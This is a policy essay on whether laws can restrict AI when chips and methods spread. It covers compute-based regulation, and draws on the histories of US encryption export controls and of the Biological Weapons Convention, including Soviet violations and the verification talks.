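# Can AI be restricted by law when chips and techniques spread and can be used in secret?

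## What the law could restrict, and how a restriction fails

Governments already restrict some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) by law. American export controls limit which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, European law places duties on the developers of very large models, and some cities forbid their police from using facial recognition. American and British legislators proposed a broader restriction in 2026, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Their bills would outlaw superintelligent AI, a term for systems far more capable than people at most mental work. The British bill would also require the government to seek an international ban, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Miotti, whose non-profit, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws.

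Critics argue that a ban would only drive the work into hiding. The fullest version of this argument is in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the time when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. Its author expects illegal laboratories to appear inside the countries that have a ban and to rent their training hardware, remotely, in countries that have none. Legal laboratories would exploit the wording of the law. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. A further point concerns finished models. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby to the effect that once someone has a downloadable model, nobody can stop that person from using it. (Mallaby favors a treaty all the same; the Free Beacon does not.)

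Supporters reply that the most advanced AI needs thousands of scarce, traceable chips. A 2026 TechCentral.ie column, *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, argues that although no one can stop people writing code, a state can stop them training models by cutting off their supply of chips. *Pause For Thought* summarizes a debate among people who all regarded AI as dangerous. It reports that they could not agree on what a pause was, but agreed to some extent that states would enforce one by monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to governments outside the pause agreement.

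These camps are largely talking about different things. The critics are mostly thinking of methods and finished models, while the supporters are thinking of large training runs.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program passes huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, for anyone to download, run and alter. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

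Both training and inference take computing work, or "compute," a word that people in the field also use for the hardware that does the work. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. For language models, engineers estimate the total for a training run as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, 4N. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

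C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law attaches extra duties, and well under the 10²⁶ that American statutes use.

Nvidia's H100, the chip in which analysts often express computing capacity, can plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 500 years for this run, and ten thousand would need about 18 days. They would also need a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives 10.2 kilowatts for a machine with eight H100s, so ten thousand chips would draw nearly 13 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

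Inference needs only the 2N FLOP per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or one part in 45 billion of the training run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and that developers can often compress models to run on fewer. A private copy is therefore nearly invisible. A service with millions of users is about as conspicuous as a training run because it fills data centers. Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload.

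### What a law can restrict

A legislature that wants less of some kind of AI can restrict a method, models above a given size, the hardware, or a use.

Methods are the hardest to control because they are in published papers, code and researchers' heads, and are easy to copy. Once people have downloaded a paper, deleting the original achieves little, a difficulty that Sastry and colleagues discuss as the "copy problem." A company can keep a method secret before publication, and Sastry and colleagues expected the leading developers to publish less than they once did. But companies keep methods secret for their own benefit, and doing so makes it harder for a regulator to know which methods are in use. A law against a line of research therefore has to restrict what people may work on, publish or get funding for.

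A large model is expensive to train but easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model above is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket drive. A size limit can be a compute threshold, above which the developer has legal duties, or a compute cap, above which training is forbidden, as in one proposed treaty. Both work mainly before and during training. When training ends, only the developer has the model. After that, its spread depends on whether the developer releases the weights and, if not, on whether it can keep hackers and dishonest employees from stealing them.

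Chips are physical objects that nobody can copy by downloading, and making more requires some of the most complex factories in the world. Their owners are mostly large companies, including cloud providers that rent out computing time, and whoever physically holds the chips can cut a user off. But a customer in one country can rent chips in another, and smugglers can move the chips themselves.

Whoever has access to a model decides how to use it, and that may be a police department or a teenager with a laptop. Uses don't spread by copying, since each one is a separate act. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep records and refuse requests, but there is no intermediary when the user has the weights. Some forbidden uses are discovered through their results, as when a victim finds a fake image of herself online, but a search or analysis that stays on one machine may leave no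 evidence for others to find.

### The case for compute

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware in a 2024 paper. They gave four reasons for focusing on compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work is not available for another's. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. When the paper was published, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for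 data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

The group also rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
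| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments by people who were arguing for the importance of compute, not measurements. Still, the contrast between the first column and the column for algorithms is hard to dispute, and it explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. The high rating for concentration in the last column is less reliable, because it reflects how few organizations train leading models and would hardly apply to a model whose weights are public.

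The paper also acknowledges gaps. Someone could conceal a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had yet shown that this could be done with an AI supercomputer. An inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what is running in it. To provide that information, the owner would have to monitor customers' work, distinguish AI work from everything else the data center does, and report on it, which would reduce customers' privacy. If distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on hardware in several separate places, became practical, developers would no longer need one large building. Some dangerous models, such as a specialized model for biological design, may also be small enough to fall far below any limit meant for frontier systems.

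*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the same argument. It was written by independent scientists whose views are not those of the UN. The Board keeps the four reasons and puts another first, that compute is necessary. The amount used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The Board is less sure about verification, the measures by which one party to a rule gains justified confidence that another is obeying it. Smugglers might divert or tamper with chips before anyone installs them in a secure site, and developers might rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Chips that could attest to their own activity do not exist at scale, and experts' estimates for that approach range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

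There is a strong case for regulating compute to control hardware and large training runs. Such regulation does little to stop a forbidden method that works at small scale, or forbidden use of a model already in circulation.

### Where a restriction can fail

A restriction on AI or an older technology can fail at four points, and each gives us a question to ask about any case.

The American bill shows how hard it is to define what the law forbids. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' own press release credits current models with automating research, so the text would seem to outlaw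 what leading laboratories already build. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, but the objection is a good one because it rests on the sponsors' own words. A compute limit avoids the problem, because a developer can calculate training compute (6ND) before starting, whereas nobody can be certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. But Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and that regulators would have to revise any threshold as algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

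Whether anyone could detect a breach depends on what the law restricts and who is looking. A prohibited building may be visible while prohibited activity inside a building is not. Satellite images, customs inspections, whistleblowers and victims can each reveal different evidence.

**Did anyone punish the breaches that came to light?** A breach can be detected and still go unpunished, because the violator may be abroad, a state, or the agency that enforces the law. The problem is worse under a treaty, because no police force has authority over the parties. For this reason, the Free Beacon argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker.

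**How much did the restriction reduce or delay the activity?** This question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires a comparison with a world without the law. A law can have a large effect even if many people are known to have broken it, while a law with no known violators may have had little effect because hardly anyone wanted to do what it restricted.

### What would count as success

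People often judge whether a ban "works" by different standards, so they can disagree even when they accept the same facts. The strictest standard allows no breaches. Miotti comes close to needing it, since he holds that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every nation, and on that view a single successful violator defeats the ban. The Free Beacon applies much the same standard to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and calls it a failure because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty began. An observer who had expected twenty would call the treaty a success.

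That observer uses a looser standard, which tolerates breaches as long as they stay small. Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm a small breach can do. Frontier training matters mostly because of its scale. At the working rate assumed above, a hidden laboratory with a hundred H100s would need about five years for the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run, and by then the legal frontier, if one still existed, would probably have moved on. But one laptop is enough to make sexual images that injure a real person, and keeping the total number of such images low does not lessen that person's injury.

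By the third standard, delay, a restriction succeeds if it gains time, even if someone eventually does what it forbids. *AI pause will likely backfire* assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, an evader who can afford only a sixteenth of the compute for a forbidden run would have to wait about ten years for falling hardware prices alone to close the gap. Better methods would shorten the wait, and controls on the sale and development of chips would lengthen it. The essay uses the trend to argue against a pause, but a ten-year delay would be a considerable achievement for a law meant to gain time for safety research, though it would be worth much less if the time went unused.

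The historical record is a poor guide to how well restrictions work, because it undercounts both breaches and restraint. People who break a rule in secret and get away with it leave few documents behind, so a count of known breaches is always a minimum. Restraint is easy to miss because hardly anyone notices a technology that never arrived. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed, and the episode is now obscure. Motives are also hard to recover. Decades later, a project that ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting can look like obedience to a norm, and real restraint can look like a judgment that the technology would never have worked. Many of the abandoned projects also offered no benefit until the end of a long and uncertain development, whereas AI developers can sell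 each model along the way, which gives them a reason to continue that the builders of those weapons lacked.

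## Encryption: export controls on a technique that could be copied

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is a method that can be written as a short piece of mathematics, which makes it among the hardest things for a law to control. For about fifty years the United States used export controls to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it largely gave up in 2000.

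*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) is a detailed history of the fight over encryption export controls, written by two people on the winning side. Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports.

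After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the State Department classed the equipment as a munition whatever its purpose. Munitions exporters needed a separate license for each sale, naming the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Software companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who their final customers were. The department could also refuse a license without considering whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

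In the 1970s IBM engineers and several academics began to publish serious work on encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrain them. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk. The agency then hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but as Diffie and Landau recount, the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. From then on the government concentrated on controlling products, and it never seriously tried to get Congress to restrict domestic use of encryption.

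### Key length and the 40-bit limit

Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. Diffie and Landau object that a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is good enough for a top-secret message. But exporters could at least check a product's key length. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. In practice, 40 bits became the limit for mass-market software sold abroad.

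A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the algorithm has no flaw, an attacker can only try them one after another, so each extra bit doubles the work:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, which implies roughly 400,000 keys a second. At that speed, cracking a 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government had adopted in 1977, would take about 5,500 years. A 128-bit key would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years, and even a computer a billion times faster would need about two million times the age of the universe. Longer keys took almost no extra work to build into a product and almost no extra computation to use, so 40-bit products were weak only because of the export rules.

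Even 40-bit encryption gave the NSA reason to worry, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording and cannot spend a month on each one. Diffie and Landau argue that if even a few percent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption, the agency would have struggled to select what to keep. As long as encryption was rare, an encrypted message stood out and was worth storing. The controls therefore had to keep encryption out of the products that most people bought, but didn't have to stop every determined user.

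### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 somebody posted it for free on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and nobody applied for an export license.

Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for three years. Unlicensed export carried a maximum penalty of 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in the *Independent*. The breach was public, but it was less clear who had committed it. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet.

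Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text, as a book. It chose a typeface that scanners read easily, so anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. The government did nothing about the book. On January 11, 1996, the prosecutors announced that they were dropping the case and declined to give reasons. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book explains the decision, since a prosecution would have raised the question of why the same text was legal on paper. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the government could confirm it.

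The decision did not change the law. A mailing-list message, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), quotes the prosecutor, William Keane, warning people not to conclude that the internet was "now free for export." Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, told supporters in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal and that people who did it would probably face prosecution.

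### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, took the rules to court. He had written a program called Snuffle, partly to show that the government had drawn its line in an absurd place. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the original. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function, in fewer than four printed pages of code. It did not even contain the hash function, so it could encrypt nothing until someone added one. The State Department told him all the same that Snuffle was a munition. He would need a license to publish the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper. (The department dropped its claim to the paper in 1995, after he had sued.)

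The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces the rulings. In April 1996 District Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules, which had replaced the State Department's.

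The government appealed, and on May 6, 1999, three judges of the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) contains the best-known statement that code is speech and a good argument against it. Judge Betty Fletcher, for the majority, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, an application referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. She stressed that the holding was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

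The government had argued that it was regulating what code does, regardless of any ideas the code might express. Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, and that a text keeps its protection even if it is also useful. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to Bernstein's own work. Nelson was surely right about most users of PGP. But the rules made it hard to separate use from discussion, because they exempted source code printed on paper and covered the same text on a floppy disk.

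Fletcher's opinion lasted less than five months. In June the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced a petition for a new hearing. On September 30 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government issued looser rules in January 2000. According to Bernstein's chronology in *Bernstein v. United States*, the court canceled the rehearing that month and returned the case to Patel in April.

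Bernstein then challenged the new rules, but in 2003 Patel held that he had no standing to sue because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. A government lawyer had assured her that researchers would not have to report every change to an algorithm and that commercial book publishers needed no license. She relied on those promises and did not decide whether the rules were constitutional (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

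In a second case, the appeals court did not withdraw its ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He added that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. He sent the case back to the lower court to consider under the new rules. Neither case ended in a final judgment that the export controls were unconstitutional.

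### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, and Diffie and Landau recall an expectation that this apparent concession would change the form of the controls more than the substance. The new rules also denied encryption the usual exceptions for software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad. Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep them out.

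The administration still hoped to allow stronger encryption in exchange for government access to the keys. In 1993 it had promoted Clipper, an 80-bit system with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but few adopted it. For 1997 and 1998 it offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery," a similar idea under a different name.

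Keys of 56 bits soon looked inadequate too. In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. Volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet found a 56-bit DES key that June, after 96 days, and another volunteer project found one in 39 days early in 1998. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke DES in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. A similar search for a 40-bit key would have taken about three seconds.

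Two months later the government allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits, without the promise of key recovery. Customers around the world already expected 128-bit keys. The administration persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. Then details emerged of Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected of commercial spying, and European governments lost interest in helping to keep encryption weak.

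In Congress, a bill to relax export controls on encryption had passed five House committees by September 1999, when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. Diffie and Landau observe that this let the administration keep control of the subject, and that Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support.

The rules of January 14, 2000 largely stopped restricting exports by key length. A company could export a retail product after a single technical review, and could ship it if the government had not replied within 30 days. People who published open-source encryption software, whose code anyone may read and alter, only had to notify the Commerce Department. Controls remained on many sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks. These exceptions were important because, as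 Diffie and Landau point out, national communications systems were the main target of American interception.

### Failure or delay?

One reading of this history is that the controls failed because a technique can be copied as text. PGP had left the country before anyone could apply for a license, and the book made trying to control the electronic version look futile. Open-source software weakened the controls further, because an American could export an operating system without encryption and foreign programmers could add it. Diffie and Landau report that most researchers ignored the law and that few people who published encryption code online complied with it.

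On the other reading, the controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for years, even inside the United States, where it was legal. Diffie and Landau hold this view, although they opposed the policy. They attribute the delay to commercial incentives. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and designers had to build security in from the start. Selling separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. A company could avoid both problems by shipping the weak version everywhere. The 1996 National Academies panel agreed that export policy was hampering the use of strong encryption at home. Its judgment carries more weight because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and many opponents of the policy had expected it to side with the government.

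Products of the time support part of this. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for export. From 1996, the international edition of Lotus Notes, an office email system, used 64-bit keys, but each message included 24 of those bits in a form the NSA could read, so the agency had to search only 40. Both companies had the stronger technique and withheld it from foreign customers because of the rules. A company willing to maintain two versions, as Netscape was, could still offer strong encryption at home, so the effect on domestic products varied. We can't judge how large that effect was from two well-known products.

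About eight and a half years passed between the release of PGP and the rules of 2000. The controls don't account for all of that delay, because, as Diffie and Landau note, encryption was also difficult to build into communications systems and most customers weren't asking for it. They judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, but for much of that time there was hardly any civilian demand to suppress. In the 1990s, which are the real test, anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it, while many ordinary buyers got 40-bit encryption or none. For an agency that needed most traffic to stay readable, this was a substantial success while it lasted.

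The two outcomes differed because the government could punish software companies more easily than individuals. It never prosecuted Zimmermann, and it would have struggled to find everyone who had copied his program. A company had an address, export sales to lose and a finished product that officials could examine before it shipped.

Export-grade encryption also outlived the export rules. Web servers and browsers had to support it in the 1990s so that American and foreign software could communicate, and many still did in 2015. It limited public keys to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to be equally strong, and Diffie and Landau equate a 650-bit public key with a 64-bit secret key. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, and the NSA's website was among those vulnerable to it. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could change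 the browser's opening request to one for export-grade encryption. The server would answer with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key within hours on rented computers and impersonate the site.

Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack that used the same kind of downgrade against a different method of agreeing on keys. Because many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, an attacker could do a week of calculations on that number and then break individual connections in about a minute each.

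## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspections, broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty between states, and it gives nobody the right to inspect their laboratories, whereas American officials could examine a software company's product before it went abroad. The convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, took effect on March 26, 1975, and now has 189 parties. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it on the first day and then built the largest biological weapons program known.

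### A definition by purpose

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

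Whether a biological agent is legal under the treaty depends on what it is for, a test lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium, but a state that put the same bacterium in a bomb would break the treaty. A state that kept a ton of it in a warehouse would find it hard to justify that amount as peaceful.

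This makes the ban broad enough to cover organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, and it would also cover a weapon designed with AI. (In August 2026, the chairman of the current treaty talks raised recent reports of AI-designed viruses, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva.) The Convention's definition has needed no revision in half a century, whereas the 40-bit limit on exported encryption was out of date within a few years.

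But the purpose of biological work can't be measured the way the length of an encryption key can. Vaccine plants and weapons plants need much of the same equipment, staff and protection against leaks. The treaty does not forbid research as such, since its list of banned activities starts with development. It also lets states prepare defenses, which can mean studying how an attack would work. Between 1997 and 2000, a contractor for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tested how well a Soviet-type bomblet would spread an agent. The American government called such work defensive. Critics pointed out that the treaty bans delivery devices outright, and lawyers still disagree about who was right.

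A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, can veto an investigation.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

In April 1974, two years after signing the treaty and eleven months before it took effect, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for producing medicines and vaccines. It employed an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five large research institutes that worked mainly for the military, three pilot plants, and five production plants that could serve civilian or military purposes. The armed forces also had their own laboratories, so the whole program was larger than Biopreparat.

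Since the 1950s, before the treaty existed, Soviet planners had been building reserve weapons capacity into new civilian factories, which the state could convert in wartime. This practice later helped conceal the capacity to break the treaty, because much of it was in buildings with a real peaceful use.

One of the military laboratories was in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from it, and at least 68 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and distributed leaflets warning residents not to buy meat from unofficial markets. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records.

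The cover story was believable because people do catch anthrax from infected livestock. In 1980, when the American government asked about the outbreak through the treaty's consultation procedure, the Soviet government gave the same explanation. Soviet doctors repeated it to American scientists in Washington in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible.

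Meselson then led the team that disproved the bad-meat explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues took an official list of the dead to the city and interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from the military laboratory's compound to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2. Bad meat from scattered markets was unlikely to have caused this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team published its findings in *Science* in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the accident.

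### What exposed the program

Western intelligence agencies suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty from the 1970s on, partly because of satellite images and reports from emigrants. The Sverdlovsk accident strengthened their suspicion, but it was evidence about one military site, not about Biopreparat.

Defectors revealed the rest. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He told British officials about a program ten times as large as their agencies had suspected. Biopreparat had existed for fifteen and a half years by then, and the treaty had been in force for all but the first. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and added much detail, although Russia had already admitted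 that the program existed.

The treaty's own procedures had produced only the false Soviet explanation about contaminated meat. Even after Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States worked outside those procedures, confronting Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid weakening him at home. They got permission to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet hosts kept the visitors out of some rooms and denied that the work was offensive, but the visitors left convinced that it was.

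Russia admitted the violation after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, ordered an end to work that violated the treaty. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. In a declaration to the UN, Russia also acknowledged an offensive program that had continued until March 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped within a few years. No government or court punished anyone for the breach.

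The treaty did make Pasechnik's information matter. Without the treaty, he would have been describing an ordinary secret arms program, like the one the United States had run until 1969.

Defectors are an unreliable means of detection, and probably least reliable against small projects. Suppose Biopreparat had 35,000 employees throughout its first fifteen years, which is an overestimate because it started smaller. That would be about 525,000 person-years of work before one senior insider reached the West. At that rate, a secret laboratory with 200 employees could expect to operate for about 2,600 years before anyone defected. This figure is only illustrative, because one defection doesn't establish a rate, few Soviet scientists could travel, and people in freer countries can resign and call a journalist. Still, a program that needs tens of thousands of people has far more who might talk.

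### Could inspectors have found it?

In 1991 the parties asked a committee of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures. It reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some could be useful in combination. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the draft was more than 200 pages long. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept routine visits to some of them and admit investigators when another state made a serious accusation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. The talks required consensus, so the rejection stopped them.

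Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The claim about cheats rests on the biology. Legitimate laboratories have the same equipment as illegal ones. A violator needs no large stockpile, because it can grow more of an organism from a small sample, and it can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. An inspection that found nothing would therefore show little, but it might still reassure everyone else. The visits of January 1991 give this claim some support, because the visitors had a defector's account to guide them and still came home without evidence their hosts would accept as proof.

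Supporters of inspection answer that proof is too high a standard. A state with Biopreparat's network of sites would have had to declare them, explain why supposed medicine factories had so much spare capacity and so many military staff, and keep its story consistent between visits. Their best example is Iraq, where UN inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991 that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. However, the Security Council had given those inspectors powers over a defeated country that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty.

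Inspections can also reassure states that others are obeying. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no program. Routine mutual visits in the 1970s might have removed one of the Soviet military's justifications, though the military probably would not have wanted to be persuaded.

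The supporters are more convincing about a program the size of Biopreparat, because an operation that large is difficult to explain away repeatedly. Mahley's objection is much stronger for a single small laboratory. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can track a scarce material that nobody can grow from a sample.

### The talks up to 2026

Formal discussion of verification remained deadlocked until 2022, when the parties set up a new working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's instructions to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures." That phrase is still in dispute. CBW Events reports that at the group's ninth session, in Geneva in August 2026, the United States questioned the references to legally binding verification and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties.

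The current draft would create another group, open to all parties, to discuss verification, but it would not send inspectors. Delegates had trouble agreeing even on what the group could discuss, and a Dutch-led team offered a compromise based on the wording of the treaty's ban. According to a United Nations transcript, the compromise had three headings: prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted most of it.

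By the end of August they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. That percentage overstates how close they are, because every agreed paragraph is provisional until all the parties accept the whole text. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that have raised objections in recent sessions. The remaining disputes are also old and hard. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, states are still deeply divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. Some want easier access for peaceful work, and others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons.

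The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the final session for December 7–11, 2026, and a conference of all the parties is due to consider the results in 2027. The chairman warned that if that conference only starts another process, the parties may be unable to put its results into effect until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding." The treaty took effect more than fifty years ago, and its parties are still negotiating whether and how to discuss inspections.

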